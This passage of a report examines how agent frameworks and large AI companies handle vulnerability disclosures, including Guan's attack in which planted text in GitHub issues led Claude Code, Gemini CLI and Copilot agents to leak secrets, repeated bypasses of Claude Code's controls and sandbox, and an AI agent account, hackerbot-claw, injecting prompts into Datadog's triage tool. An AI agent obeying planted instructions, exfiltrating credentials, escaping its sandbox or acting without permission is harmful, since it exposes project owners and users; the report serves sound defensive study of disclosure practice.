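Of the other four, huntr marked two as duplicates and two as informative. In each of the paid reports, the injection was a way to exploit an ordinary bug. OSV's *CVE-2024-3098* (2024) describes one of these bugs, in which LlamaIndex did not check code properly before running it. The flaw let an attacker get around an earlier repair, much as happened with LangChain's calculator. But Lusk's planted document only made the agent choose the wrong tool, and LlamaIndex had no faulty check to repair.

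None of the three most recent reports about prompts, dated June 2025 to January 2026, earned anything. More than two dozen reports on the page are dated 22 June 2025 and marked "informative", probably because someone went through a backlog that day. Only one of them has prompt injection in its title, and many describe conventional flaws such as database injection. A similar report might have received more individual attention two months earlier or later, so the page doesn't really show that LlamaIndex had become stricter about prompt injection.

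Lusk could have asked LlamaIndex to add a sentence to its documentation, as with the feature request to IronClaw. An exclusion from the security policy doesn't prevent such requests, but it seems to discourage researchers from contacting the maintainers at all. LlamaIndex could help by telling researchers where to send useful findings that it doesn't consider vulnerabilities.

### What seven projects promise

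A researcher who wanted to repeat Lusk's audit would have to work out each project's rules before sending it a report. Several projects have rules that don't mention prompt injection, so their responses are harder to predict than OpenClaw's.

CrewAI's current policy is the clearest of the seven compared here. It excludes "Generic 'the LLM can be jailbroken' findings without a crewAI-specific defect". As at LangChain and OpenClaw, the reporter has to show what is wrong with the framework itself. Jailbreaking usually means getting a model to break its maker's rules, which isn't quite the same as prompt injection, but the requirement works for both. The April 2026 flaws would meet it, since falling back to a weaker sandbox was CrewAI's own mistake. CrewAI's earlier policy, still available in February 2026, had no such clause.

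AutoGen is Microsoft's framework for agents that talk to one another. According to Microsoft's *Reporting a Security Vulnerability*, all its open-source projects must use the company's central security team, so AutoGen's maintainers don't set their own procedure. In AutoGen's security policy, Microsoft promises a response within 24 hours. Microsoft's *Open Source Bounty Program* offers $300 to $15,000 for serious flaws in some Microsoft projects, including the newer Microsoft Agent Framework, but explicitly excludes AutoGen.

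The projects browser-use, which lets an agent operate a web browser, and Dify, a platform for building AI applications, direct reporters to GitHub's private form. The workflow tool n8n gave an email address for reports in November 2025 and promised an answer within 48 hours. Goose, an agent that runs on the user's computer, covers prompt injection in its user guides. Its *Prompt Injection Detection* describes a feature that users can turn on to catch potentially harmful commands before they run.

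| Project | Date of the text | Where to report | Promised first reply | Bounty | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LlamaIndex | By March 2025 | huntr, with email for other concerns | None in the policy; huntr's page gives 20 days | Through huntr, usually $20 to $1,500 | Not mentioned, though Lusk describes an explicit exclusion |
| CrewAI | 2026 | GitHub's private form or email | 2 business days | None | "Generic 'the LLM can be jailbroken' findings" excluded unless CrewAI has a defect |
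| AutoGen | Undated | Microsoft's central security team | 24 hours | Not in the open-source programme | Not mentioned |
| browser-use | Undated | GitHub's private form | None | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Goose | Undated user guides | Not covered in the guides | Not covered | Not covered | Treated as a risk, with optional detection |
| Dify | June 2026 | GitHub's private form | None | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
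| n8n | November 2025 | Email | 48 hours | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

A policy that doesn't mention prompt injection leaves the decision to whoever reviews the report. That can favour the reporter, because no rule prevents the reviewer from accepting an unusual case. But two similar reports could get different answers, and researchers can't tell beforehand whether the work is worth doing. The omission is most surprising at browser-use, because its agents read web pages written by strangers.

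Goose's detector can use a second model to classify suspicious text, with a threshold the user can adjust. Someone will always find wording that gets past it, and the CVE Program normally wouldn't count that as a vulnerability by itself. Goose also offers an independent reviewing agent and a sandbox for Macs. A sandbox escape would be much easier to report, because the sandbox is supposed to contain the agent even when a prompt injection succeeds.

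Maintainers' responses to reports about filters that inspect commands would make a useful comparison, but SC Media's *Shell injection flaw found in 10 of 11 open-source AI agents* (2026), a short account of Adversa AI's survey, doesn't include any.

Bounties can also influence which reports projects receive. Microsoft's open-source programme doesn't normally pay for flaws it resolves only by changing the documentation, and projects often respond to prompt injection reports with just a warning there. A researcher who needs the money therefore has a reason to look for conventional bugs in Agent Framework instead, even if an undocumented risk would affect more people.

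### Deadlines and publication

A promised reply time is only useful if the reporter can do something when the project misses it. CrewAI's policy offers reporters the most in this respect. After the acknowledgement, they should get a substantive answer within 10 business days and an update at least every 14 days. CrewAI also promises to tell reporters in a single reply if a report is out of scope, and by default it publishes the fix and the advisory within 90 days. Its earlier policy promised only the two-day acknowledgement and asked reporters to allow a "reasonable window" before publishing.

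Without published timelines, outsiders can't check whether CrewAI keeps these promises. But the promises address the difficulties Rehberger and Khan had, because a reporter who had heard nothing after two weeks would know something had gone wrong.

Dify's rule on publication suits prompt injection better than OpenClaw's request to wait for a fix. Dify asks reporters to wait to publish until the maintainers have reviewed the flaw and, "where appropriate", made a fix or mitigation available. If the maintainers review a report and decide that no fix is needed, the reporter can apparently publish. But Dify sets no deadlines, so a reporter could wait indefinitely for the review.

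n8n has explained its reasons for secrecy before a release in more detail. In n8n's account of how it handles vulnerability disclosure, the company points out that attackers can sometimes exploit a flaw within hours of seeing its repair. n8n therefore develops critical fixes privately and publishes the code change, the new version and the advisory on the same day.

n8n gives its cloud customers and registered users at least 48 hours' notice before releasing an update for a serious flaw. Some users who run n8n on their own servers wanted more notice because they have to test updates before installing them. n8n replied that a longer notice period could force it to hold back a finished fix. That argument is fair for a bug with a clear fix, but it doesn't apply to prompt injection that n8n can't fix, where users might need a warning long before any update exists.

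n8n also argues that its many advisories reflect closer scrutiny more than poor security, which is plausible for OpenClaw too.

More channels don't always make reporting easier. n8n later opened a formal vulnerability disclosure programme that covers only the systems on its list. A user called amadhan882 had found possible flaws in the automated tasks of n8n's code repository, but the list appeared to include only n8n's cloud services, so they asked on n8n's community forum, *Where to report GitHub Actions workflow security findings?* Another user suggested the security email address. Asking before sending anything was sensible, because Cline's compromised release had begun with a flaw in the same kind of automation.

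## How large companies handled comparable reports

Large AI companies also make agents that read text from strangers, and researchers have reported similar flaws to them. These companies have security staff and bug bounty programmes, so if they also leave flaws unfixed or undisclosed, a lack of staff can't fully explain what happened at Cline or OpenHands.

Some of the companies' agents are open source too. Google releases its coding agent, Gemini CLI, under an open-source licence, and OpenAI does the same with the command-line version of its agent, Codex. Anthropic keeps the main code of Claude Code proprietary but publishes some of the software around it. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, doesn't publish the code of its Copilot agent. An open-source licence lets outsiders read the code and check a fix, but the company still decides who answers a report, whether to pay the reporter and whether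 to tell users.

### The same attack on three agents

*Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (Guan, 2026) describes attacks on three agents that work on GitHub. Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review checks proposed code changes for flaws, Google's Gemini CLI Action responds to issues, and GitHub's Copilot Agent writes code for issues that people assign to it. Aonan Guan found the Anthropic flaw first, then tried the same approach on other agents with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University. All three agents had access to a project's passwords and keys while they read issues or pull requests from outsiders, so text planted there could lead them to reveal those secrets on GitHub.

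Some projects that used the agents were more exposed than others. By default, GitHub withholds secrets from automated tasks triggered by an outsider's pull request, so the attack on Anthropic's agent mainly threatened projects that had changed this setting. The Copilot attack worked only if someone at the project assigned the hostile issue to the agent, but the instructions planted in the issue were invisible on the page.

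| Company | Decision | Payment | Change | Advisory or CVE by 15 April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Accepted, with a severity of 9.4 out of 10 | $100 | Blocked one tool and added security advice to the documentation | None |
| Google | Accepted | $1,337 | Added protective instructions to the model's prompt | None |
| GitHub | Closed, then reopened | $500 | No specific repair announced | None |

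SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* lists the same three payments. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties* calls Google's payment undisclosed, but Guan states the amount.

Anthropic's response is the hardest to classify because it rated the flaw as critical but paid very little for it and told Guan that the agent "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection". An open-source project might have used almost the same words to close the report as by design. Anthropic's repair blocked one tool, but Guan pointed out that others could do the same job. He recommended allowing only the tools that a code review needs, much as Khan had advised Cline. Guan told SecurityWeek that he had not tried to fully bypass the repair.

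Google's fix also left the agent's tools unchanged. The new instructions may make the model more cautious, but planted text can still cause the model to ignore them. Under OpenClaw's policy, they would not count as a security boundary.

Before Guan's report, GitHub had given its agent more defenses than the other two companies had given theirs. A filter kept secrets away from the commands the agent ran, a scanner looked for leaked secrets and a firewall restricted its connections. Guan got past all three. GitHub nevertheless closed the report, saying that the issue was known and that its staff could not reproduce it. Guan then took apart the released program and showed that GitHub had built the filter to prevent this kind of leak. GitHub reopened the report and paid, but still called the problem an architectural limitation. It dismissed the report in February and paid in March, according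 to VibecodedThis's *Researchers Hijacked Claude Code, Gemini CLI, and GitHub Copilot Using GitHub Comments*.

Fewer researchers could have won that argument, because it required reverse engineering. If the agent had been open source, Guan could have linked to the filter's code. The report would also have had a good chance of being accepted under OpenClaw's narrowed policy, because the attack bypassed protections written in ordinary code.

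### Who needed an advisory?

After publication, Guan complained mainly that none of the companies had warned users. He told The Register that some users were "pinned to a vulnerable version", meaning they had chosen to stay on one specific version and would not receive the fix automatically. Without an advisory, he said, they might never learn they were vulnerable or under attack.

This criticism is strongest for Anthropic. Projects chose which version of its review agent to run, and Anthropic had rated the flaw critical. With an advisory, they would have known to update, to check which outsiders could trigger the agent, and to replace any keys that might have leaked. The criticism is weaker for GitHub, which runs the Copilot agent as a service and can change it for everyone. But even there, customers could have used a warning to look for suspicious issues they had already assigned to Copilot.

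The companies may have thought an advisory was unsuitable because they had only reduced the weakness, not eliminated it. That is a poor reason to publish nothing, since GitHub's own guidance allows advisories for flaws without a fix.

### Gemini CLI: a repair in eight days

Google handled another report about Gemini CLI much more openly. According to Hackread's *Google Fixes CVSS 10 Gemini CLI Vulnerability Enabling GitHub Issue-Based RCE*, the security company Pillar reported a flaw on 16 April, the day after Guan's post. On 20 April, Pillar demonstrated an attack that could have let an outsider change Gemini CLI's source code. Google had released fixes and an advisory by 24 April.

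The advisory, which OSV's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026) reproduces, has the maximum severity score of 10. It describes ways to bypass two of Gemini CLI's protections, the check that a folder is trustworthy and the list of tools the agent may use. Google therefore had faulty code to fix, whereas Guan's report had mostly shown that the agent had too much access. The attack also threatened Google's control over its releases, as the attack Khan found had threatened Cline's.

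Google made a stricter repair to Gemini CLI, changing how it decides what to trust when no one is present to approve actions. Underhill (2026), in *Black Hat 2026*, calls this a breaking change, meaning that some existing set-ups would stop working until their owners adjusted them. LangChain and Cline had mostly repaired flaws when they could keep the feature. Evidently, a company will sometimes accept more disruption to fix a severe enough flaw.

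Google may have known about the problem for longer than eight days. MITRE's *CVE-2026-12537* (2026) credits Elad Meged of the security company Novee and Devansh Batham, not Pillar, for a flaw that Google fixed in the same versions. Either of them may have reported it before 16 April.

The CVE also came late. Lutra Security's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in Gemini CLI CI/CD Workflows* (2026) shows that Google reserved the identifier on 17 June and published the record on 24 June, two months after the advisory. Users who followed GitHub's advisories could have updated in April, but those who relied only on the CVE list would have waited until late June.

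### Claude Code: one repair after another

Meged also found flaws in Claude Code and Codex, and presented all the attacks at the Black Hat security conference in August. He had tested the agents in their makers' own repositories with default settings. Witts (2026) notes in *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex* that the companies therefore could not blame a user's configuration. OpenClaw's and OpenCode's policies exclude many reports on those grounds.

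Anthropic needed three rounds of fixes for the version of Claude Code that runs on GitHub. Meged first got past the checks on commands, so Anthropic stopped the agent from running commands. He then extracted secrets through actions the agent could take without approval, and later through an outside website it was allowed to contact. Each fix blocked a working attack, but the agent still read strangers' text while it had secrets and some way to send them out.

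Anthropic published an advisory for the last of these flaws. In GitLab's copy, Anthropic thanks Novee and tells users with automatic updates that they already have the fix. OSV's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026) lists 23 June as the publication date and 2.1.163 as the fixed version. The record's three CWE labels cover an overly permissive list, exposure of sensitive information and a hidden channel for data. As with LangChain's core flaw, none is the label for prompt injection, although an attacker needed to get untrusted text to the model.

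The Korean news article *클로드 코드 원격실행 결함, 앤트로픽 “설계대로” 해명* (송, 2026) reports that Anthropic defended Claude Code's behaviour as designed. This is hard to reconcile with the three repairs and the CVE, unless Anthropic was responding to only part of what Meged had shown. Anthropic had given Guan a similarly mixed response. It described the agent as unsuited to hostile text, but also tried to block the attack.

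Other researchers found related flaws at about the same time. Microsoft (2026) reported in June that Claude Code's GitHub agent could expose a project's secrets after reading an issue or similar material. trackr.live's *One GitHub Issue, Production Credentials* explains that Anthropic had restricted the tool that ran commands but not the one that read files, and lists 2.1.128 as the fixed version. It also describes a separate report by RyotaK, of the security company GMO Flatt, who found about fifty ways around the agent's controls. Cline's issue sorter had used the same Anthropic software.

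These findings support Guan's objection to blocking tools one at a time, although they concern a different Anthropic agent from the one he tested. They also show that frequent repairs can be a mixed sign, because Anthropic kept responding but its users had to keep updating and could easily mistake one repair for a complete fix.

### Codex: a repair for OpenAI and advice for everyone else

In OpenAI's repository, Codex ran in two stages. Planted text could make it write instructions to a file during the first stage, and the second stage, which had more permissions, treated that file as trustworthy. OpenAI separated the stages and documented the file as untrusted input. Underhill lists no CVE for this flaw and warns that organisations with similar arrangements may still be vulnerable.

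OpenAI's choice is partly defensible because it can't redesign every customer's automated tasks. But organisations that had copied its setup needed to know that OpenAI had found it unsafe. A change to the documentation reaches only the people who read it again. Cline's plan to respond to Mindgard with better guidance had the same weakness.

OpenAI had responded more forcefully to a conventional security flaw in Codex. According to *The Branch Name That Stole Your Tokens* (2026), researchers at the security company BeyondTrust reported in December 2025 that Codex passed part of a request to the operating system unchecked. Someone who could already edit a project's code could use this to steal GitHub access tokens. OpenAI gave the flaw its highest priority and had fully fixed it by 5 February 2026. The flaw affected every version of Codex and was much easier to locate and fix than prompt injection,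 so its priority doesn't prove that OpenAI takes prompt injection less seriously.

### Claude Code's sandbox

Anthropic has also fixed sandbox flaws with very different amounts of publicity. Claude Code's optional network sandbox is supposed to limit which websites the agent's commands can contact. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Silently Patches Claude Code Sandbox Bypass* describes two ways around it. In the first, a setting that should have blocked all connections allowed them all. Anthropic released a fix on 26 November 2025, and that flaw has a CVE.

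Anthropic published a fix for a Claude Code flaw that could bypass sandbox restrictions in a public code repository on 27 March 2026. It included the fix in Claude Code 2.1.88 four days later but did not mention it in the release notes, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Patches Claude Code Vulnerability That Could Bypass Sandbox Restrictions*. Guan reported the flaw on 3 April, and Anthropic closed his report as a duplicate of its own finding.

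*Even Claude agrees*, a news article from May, quotes Anthropic's answer that "Anyone can view" the code change. Guan accepted Anthropic's dates but said they were not the main issue. His objection was reasonable because the change was in a separate component's repository. Claude Code users would have had to watch that repository, recognise the change as a security fix and work out which release contained it.

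Closing the report as a duplicate was reasonable, since Anthropic had fixed the flaw a week before Guan wrote. Whether or not Guan deserved a bounty, users who had relied on the sandbox to protect private data still had reason to want a notice, so they could check what their agents had sent out before the fix.

Anthropic does publish advisories for some of its sandbox flaws. GitLab's *CVE-2026-25725* (2026) describes a February advisory about a settings file that the sandbox failed to protect, and GitLab's *CVE-2026-39861* (2026) describes an April advisory about a way to write files outside the permitted folder. The April advisory appeared three weeks after the unannounced repair. Anthropic has not publicly explained why it issued an advisory for one flaw and not the other.

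Anthropic (2026) also keeps a public record of flaws that its models have found in open-source software, and notes there that some maintainers have released fixes without an advisory. Anthropic did the same in March.

### Large companies and smaller projects compared

The cases allow a rough comparison on four measures, though the dates are often missing.

| Measure | Large companies | Smaller companies and projects |
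|---|---|---|
| First reply | No dated first replies, but all three companies gave Guan a decision | One day at LangChain for Porat's report, 63 days at Cline for Mindgard's, almost five months at OpenHands for a direct answer to Rehberger |
| Payment | $100 to $1,337 for Guan's findings | $4,000 from LangChain for Porat's finding, up to $1,500 from LlamaIndex, normally nothing from OpenClaw |
| Repair | 8 days for Gemini CLI, 36 to 66 days for the conventional Codex flaw | Hours for Lusk's findings at OpenClaw, 19 days for LangChain's core flaw, 39 days for Cline's issue sorter |
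| Public notice | None for Guan's April findings, but advisories for Gemini CLI and several Claude Code flaws | Advisories from LangChain, OpenCode and OpenClaw, but none for OpenHands's image leak |

The companies' clearest advantage is that they have working channels for reports. Guan received a decision from GitHub that he could dispute, whereas Khan spent more than a month trying to get anyone at Cline to read his report. Anthropic has merged its separate disclosure programme into its bug bounty, so reporters have fewer places to choose from. In its bounty policy, Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish, a clearer position than All Hands AI's request for silence with no end date. By late 2026 Anthropic had hired Lindsey Cerkovnik to lead its work on vulnerability disclosure, according to SecurityWeek.

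Even with that advantage, the companies may not reply quickly. When Anthropic reports flaws in other people's projects, it aims to involve an outside coordinator if a maintainer hasn't responded within 15 days. The public accounts include too few dates to check whether Anthropic responds that quickly to reports about its own agents.

The companies paid less, despite having far more money. LangChain's single payment to Porat was about twice what Guan's three findings earned together, and 40 times what Anthropic paid for a flaw it rated critical. The difference partly reflects what each programme rewards. Porat had found a definite bug in a widely used library, while GitHub regarded Guan's finding as a limitation it already knew about. Payments may also have become less dependable since then. In May, The New Stack's *GitHub will start paying some bug bounty hunters in swag* (2026) reported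 that some people who report bugs to GitHub would receive merchandise instead of cash.

Repair times at large companies and smaller projects overlap too much to favour either group. A fast repair can be partial, as Anthropic's successive patches show, and the longest delays at smaller projects came before anyone had properly read the report. Public notice was also uneven. Google published an advisory with the Gemini CLI repair but none for Guan's earlier finding about the same product. OpenClaw published hundreds of advisories, though it had no budget for bounties.

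Comparing how different companies handled the same flaw would be more informative than these averages. Rehberger's image leak allows something close to that comparison. Microsoft and the much smaller company behind Amp both fixed leaks of this kind, while Cline and OpenHands left reports of theirs unanswered for months, so company size can't be the only explanation.

Large companies also disagree with one another. Hyrax (2026), in a software company's blog post, compares their responses to reports that a coding agent could run a planted program in place of the intended one:

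- Amazon's cloud division, AWS, fixed its agent promptly and assigned a CVE with a severity of 8.8.
- GitHub accepted the report, assigned a CVE and paid a bounty, but later lowered the severity.
- Google acknowledged the problem without giving a date for a repair.
- OpenAI closed the report as "Not Applicable".

The flaw may have been more dangerous in some of these agents than in others, which would justify part of the difference. But all four companies could afford to investigate and fix it. They disagreed about how serious it was, and OpenAI also differed from the others on whether the report qualified.

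## Who sends the reports and who sorts them

AWS, GitHub, Google and OpenAI responded differently to reports of much the same flaw. Severity is partly a matter of judgment, and the people judging it usually have their own interests. A reporter may want customers, a bounty, a publication or a job. A maintainer may prefer a lower rating because it makes the project look safer and the repair less urgent.

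### Who gets the credit

An advisory can credit the people who found the flaw. In mid-February 2026, Fort, AISLE's chief scientist, counted the credits on all 73 advisories that OpenClaw had published. AISLE, which sells an AI system that finds and repairs flaws, ranked first in the count.

| Credited source | Advisories | Rated critical or high |
|---|---|---|
| AISLE | 15 | 10 |
| vincentkoc | 9 | 4 |
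| p80n-sec | 6 | 4 |
| yueyueL | 5 | 5 |
| akhmittra | 5 | 1 |
| aether-ai-agent | 4 | 2 |
| Everyone else | 31 | 23 |

The credits add up to 75 because a few advisories name several reporters. Fort wrote that AISLE's findings "skew toward the top of the severity scale", and the other reporters' findings skewed almost as much. Critical and high ratings made up 67% of AISLE's findings and about 65% of theirs.

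The table also casts doubt on the claim by Suwansathit and colleagues that these 73 advisories came from a coordinated audit. At least 14 people or teams were involved if nobody outside the top six had more than four credits. AISLE also says it began on its own initiative.

Some reporters were close to the project. The account vincentkoc appears to belong to Vincent Koc, whom GitHub later listed as chief architect of the OpenClaw Foundation. The name aether-ai-agent suggests that an AI agent found those flaws, but a credit doesn't show how much a person checked. A later record in GCVE (2026), a public database of flaws, credits an individual as the reporter and Tencent's Keen Security Lab as the finder. Tencent also supplies OpenClaw with full-time maintainers, so the same company can both find a flaw and handle the report about it.

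### What reporters gain

Security companies also use the flaws they publish as advertising. On its website, AISLE displays its total of 231 CVEs in 57 projects, 94 of them rated high or critical. Next to its account of the flaws it reported in curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, AISLE invites readers to see what its system can find in their own code. AISLE has become a supplier to the curl project, which now uses that system.

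A security company that reports flaws benefits from finding many of them and rating them as severe, but a careless report could also lose it a future customer. depthfirst, which found an early flaw in OpenClaw's gateway, promises in *Our Approach to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* that an engineer verifies every finding it reports to an open-source project. The company also includes a suggested fix.

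Companies compete to assign CVE identifiers to the flaws. Gooding (2026), in *OpenClaw Advisory Surge Highlights Gaps Between GHSA and CVE Tracking*, reports that the vulnerability data company VulnCheck called "DIBS" on 170 OpenClaw advisories that had no CVE. The identifiers would help users track the flaws and also improve the data VulnCheck provides to its customers.

Independent researchers often want to change how companies behave. Rehberger's August series aimed to raise awareness and hold unresponsive companies to account, according to Embrace the Red's *The Month of AI Bugs* (2025). A campaign like this favours dramatic examples, and it can also draw attention to flaws that nobody would pay a bounty for.

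Steinberger complains on OpenClaw's blog that academics need results they can publish, and that an agent with weak settings produces more of them. He is writing about *Agents of Chaos*, a February 2026 paper in which twenty researchers attacked six OpenClaw agents for two weeks. He says the researchers turned off protections, gave the agents broad access and didn't make this clear at first. This is only Steinberger's side, and OpenClaw's current defaults also leave the sandbox off.

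Newcomers to security can use a CVE as evidence of skill. Steinberger calls each one against OpenClaw "a career trophy", and a critical flaw is more impressive than a minor one. Ambition may help explain why OpenClaw's maintainers closed so many reports labelled critical as invalid, but so may AI tools that overrate what they find. Some newcomers are careful, as Lusk was. GCVE credits one account, qclawer, in 46 records, the latest ten of which all concern OpenClaw. It is unclear from the records whether the person behind the account wanted a career, a safer agent or something else.

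Ordinary users mostly want help. Akhond and colleagues searched more than 25,000 Reddit posts about OpenClaw from January to July 2026 and found 162 that described a concrete security concern. One user complained that the agent had started sending messages on Discord and Instagram without permission. Users have little reason to exaggerate a severity score, but they may not know whether they have found a flaw or chosen a risky setting. The researchers assigned about two CWE labels to each Reddit post and about one to each GitHub issue, probably because Reddit users described whole set-ups with several problems.

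Public GitHub issues can lead to changes that a private report of prompt injection might not. One issue in the study was about weak logging that made injections hard to detect, and the fix improved the logs. Another led to a screen that shows the agent's pending actions for the user to approve. Both concerned missing safeguards, as did Lusk's feature request to IronClaw.

### The load on maintainers

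An AI scanner's reports are only as reliable as the checking done by whoever runs it, and many people apparently do very little. In March 2026, Christopher Robinson, chief technology officer of the Open Source Security Foundation, estimated in Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* that a popular project used to receive two or three reports a week, and a less popular one about one a month. Some projects were now getting hundreds at a time, and a single report could take a maintainer two to eight hours.

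Many reporters also lacked the knowledge to answer follow-up questions, according to Robinson. Maintainers normally rely on the reporter to explain how the attack works and help test a fix. If the reporter can't, the maintainers have to do that work themselves.

Axios partly blames OpenClaw, which lets almost anyone set up an agent that searches for flaws and submits reports on its own. OpenClaw's maintainers also receive many such reports. In the talk *State of the Claw*, Steinberger (2026) counted 1,142 reports, about 16.6 a day. If each took two to eight hours, sorting them would require 4 to 17 people working eight hours every day. The lower end is more realistic because maintainers can close obvious duplicates quickly. Reports rarely came with a useful fix, although OpenClaw's policy requires one.

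Reports have also increased for software other than agents. The rclone project, which makes a tool for copying files to cloud storage, received about 20 security reports through GitHub in its first ten years. In August, Willison (2026) quoted its maintainer, Nick Craig-Wood, as saying he had just dealt with more than 40 in a month. GitHub was taking three to four weeks to assign a CVE, up from two or three days, so Craig-Wood had to release fixes without one.

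Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, reports that the OpenInfra Foundation, which hosts the cloud software OpenStack, published 20 advisories in one quarter of 2026, compared with 2 in all of 2025. The quarterly rate rose fortyfold, though the newsletter calls the increase tenfold.

Projects have responded by making reports less attractive or harder to send. The curl project stopped paying bounties, and OpenCode threatens to ban people who send AI-generated reports. The maintainers of Pi, the framework underneath OpenClaw, were getting 30 to 50 AI-generated issues a day. According to the newsletter MyClaw, Pi now automatically closes issues and pull requests from people who haven't yet shown they can contribute useful work. This saves time, but it could also close a newcomer's report of a real flaw before anyone reads it.

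### Are AI-found flaws mostly invalid?

The share of useful reports seems to depend heavily on the project and the date. Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, estimated that fewer than 5% of its bounty reports in 2025 were legitimate. By August 2026, Craig-Wood found that about 75% of rclone's reports contained something worth examining. That is a looser standard than a confirmed vulnerability, but it probably doesn't explain the whole difference. AI tools had also improved, and curl had been offering money for reports. In slides from 2026, Stenberg contrasts "AI slop security reports" with an "awesome AI tool finding bugs".

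Maintainers and reporters can see the same reports differently, as an argument on the oss-security mailing list shows. Jeremy Stanley, who coordinates vulnerability reports for OpenStack, started the thread *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* on 28 April. He described an almost endless flood of reports from people using language models. He was tempted to assume that others could easily find any flaw a model had found, and to stop handling such flaws in secret.

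On 24 May, ROI AI (2026) disagreed in a message signed Jacob. Jacob had reported about a dozen issues to OpenStack, and said Stanley had not called any of them invalid or a duplicate. Jacob thought people were exaggerating both problems, and argued that duplicates help maintainers decide what to fix first. OpenStack had also made public one serious report, which Jacob would not have sent if publication had seemed likely.

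Jacob's experience is some evidence against dismissing every AI-assisted report, but it covers only one reporter's submissions, and an overworked team's silence doesn't confirm that the reports were valid. Jacob claimed to want a more secure OpenStack, not credit, though the message came from a company's sales address. Stanley complained mostly about volume and secrecy, and many valid reports would cause the same difficulty. They might even create more work than false ones, because maintainers would have to fix each flaw instead of just closing the report.

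### People, companies and software that sort reports

Most of OpenClaw's maintainers have other jobs, according to Steinberger. Engineers from companies such as NVIDIA help them review reports. These companies bring skills that volunteers may lack, but they also influence which flaws get attention. Steinberger wrote in the spring that most of the extra protection was against threats in multi-user set-ups, which most owners never face. The maintainers added it because companies were starting to use OpenClaw, and some of the changes removed features from ordinary users.

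Steinberger also thinks severity scores can be misleading because they don't reflect how people use the software. One flaw got the maximum score even though it involved a type of restricted device access that he thinks nobody really uses. How widely a feature is used should affect how urgently maintainers act. But Steinberger has an obvious interest in a lower rating, and anyone who does use the feature still needs the warning.

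OpenClaw uses a program called ClawSweeper to sort public issues and pull requests. Steinberger said that automated tools couldn't yet settle every security report and people still had to read them carefully. AI also helps to write fixes. When Segal and colleagues found signs of a coding agent in a fix, the agent was most often Claude. Their count of these fixes is probably too low, since developers don't have to disclose using an agent.

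### Pull requests written by agents

AI-written fixes need review too. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (Siddiq, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests that five coding agents submitted to 2,807 GitHub projects. The projects cover software in general, so the results don't show how agent frameworks treat AI-written changes.

The researchers searched the titles and descriptions for security terms, then read the 2,598 matches. They judged 1,293 to be about security, or 3.85% of the total. The search may have missed security changes that didn't use any of the terms.

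| | Security | Other |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests merged or rejected | 1,130 | 30,154 |
| Share merged | 61.5% | 77.3% |
| Median time to a decision | 3.92 hours | 0.11 hours (about 7 minutes) |
| Mean time to a decision | 97 hours | 38 hours |

At the median, decisions on security-related pull requests took about 36 times as long as decisions on other pull requests. Siddiq and colleagues conclude that people examine security changes more carefully, which is plausible, but the overall medians greatly exaggerate the effect. For each agent separately, security changes took only 1.2 to 3.5 times as long. The overall gap is larger because two agents, OpenAI's Codex and Cursor, wrote about 70% of all the pull requests but less than 30% of the security-related ones, and people usually decided on their work within about an hour, and on Codex's within minutes. A decision within minutes also suggests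 that the person who ran the agent often accepted its work without much review.

Merge rates for security changes ranged from 50% for GitHub's Copilot to 87% for Codex. Maintainers merged 54% of the changes that repaired a specific vulnerability and 65% of those that added a security feature. These rates don't measure whether the changes were safe or correct.

The researchers also looked for early signs of rejection, and a long title was the strongest of the simple features they tested. Rejected pull requests had titles of 60 characters on average, compared with 53 for merged ones, and changed about 2,700 lines of code instead of 1,900. Security words in the title made little difference. These features don't predict much. A model based on them was right 58% of the time, while always guessing "merged" would have been right about 62% of the time. The researchers had adjusted the model to give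 extra weight to rejections, which lowers its overall accuracy. A model given the full title and description was right 71% of the time.

A reporter who attaches an AI-written fix would probably do well to keep it short, because maintainers have to read every line. But this study can't show whether shortening a particular fix would get it accepted.

### hackerbot-claw: when a pull request is the attack

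Some issues and pull requests are attacks. In *When an AI agent came knocking*, Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper describe how an account called hackerbot-claw targeted the monitoring company Datadog. The account said it was an AI agent running on Claude Opus 4.5. Between 27 February and 2 March 2026, it opened 16 pull requests and two issues and wrote eight comments across nine repositories belonging to six organisations.

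Datadog uses a language model to check the nearly 10,000 internal and external pull requests it receives every week. At 5:26 a.m. UTC on 27 February, this system flagged a hostile pull request seconds after it appeared. A second followed 18 minutes later. Both exploited an ordinary bug in one of the repository's automated tasks, which treated part of the submission as a command. The first attempt failed, but the second ran the attacker's code and added a harmless change on a separate branch.

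Datadog's staff checked what the attacker could have reached and found that no important secrets were at risk. Company-wide rules had prevented the automated task from changing the main code or its releases. The staff merged a fix at 4:28 p.m., about eleven hours after the first pull request.

About two hours after the first attack, the same account opened two issues in another Datadog repository. Both contained prompt injection aimed at a Claude-based tool that assigns new issues to teams, much like Cline's issue sorter. Claude recognised the planted instructions and did its normal job. Hamsen and colleagues also concluded that a successful injection would not have exposed sensitive secrets or let the attacker change the code.

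The tool's limited permissions are more reassuring than Claude's refusal. An automated attacker can easily make 100 attempts, and Anthropic estimated that this many gave an attacker a 21.7% chance of getting an injection past Claude Opus 4.6, a newer model than the one hackerbot-claw claimed to use.

Datadog's account is also marketing, since the alerts went through a security product that Datadog sells. But Datadog admits that one attack worked, and gives times that outsiders can compare with the public record. Most small projects couldn't match Datadog's staff or scanner, but they could copy the narrow permissions, which limited the damage even after the attacker's code ran.

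### What faster attacks do to a 90-day delay

Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge computer scientist who helps maintain the OCaml programming language, argues that AI agents can now turn a small public clue into a working attack, which makes coordinated disclosure less effective. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) summarises his argument, which concludes that projects need to fix and release software faster.

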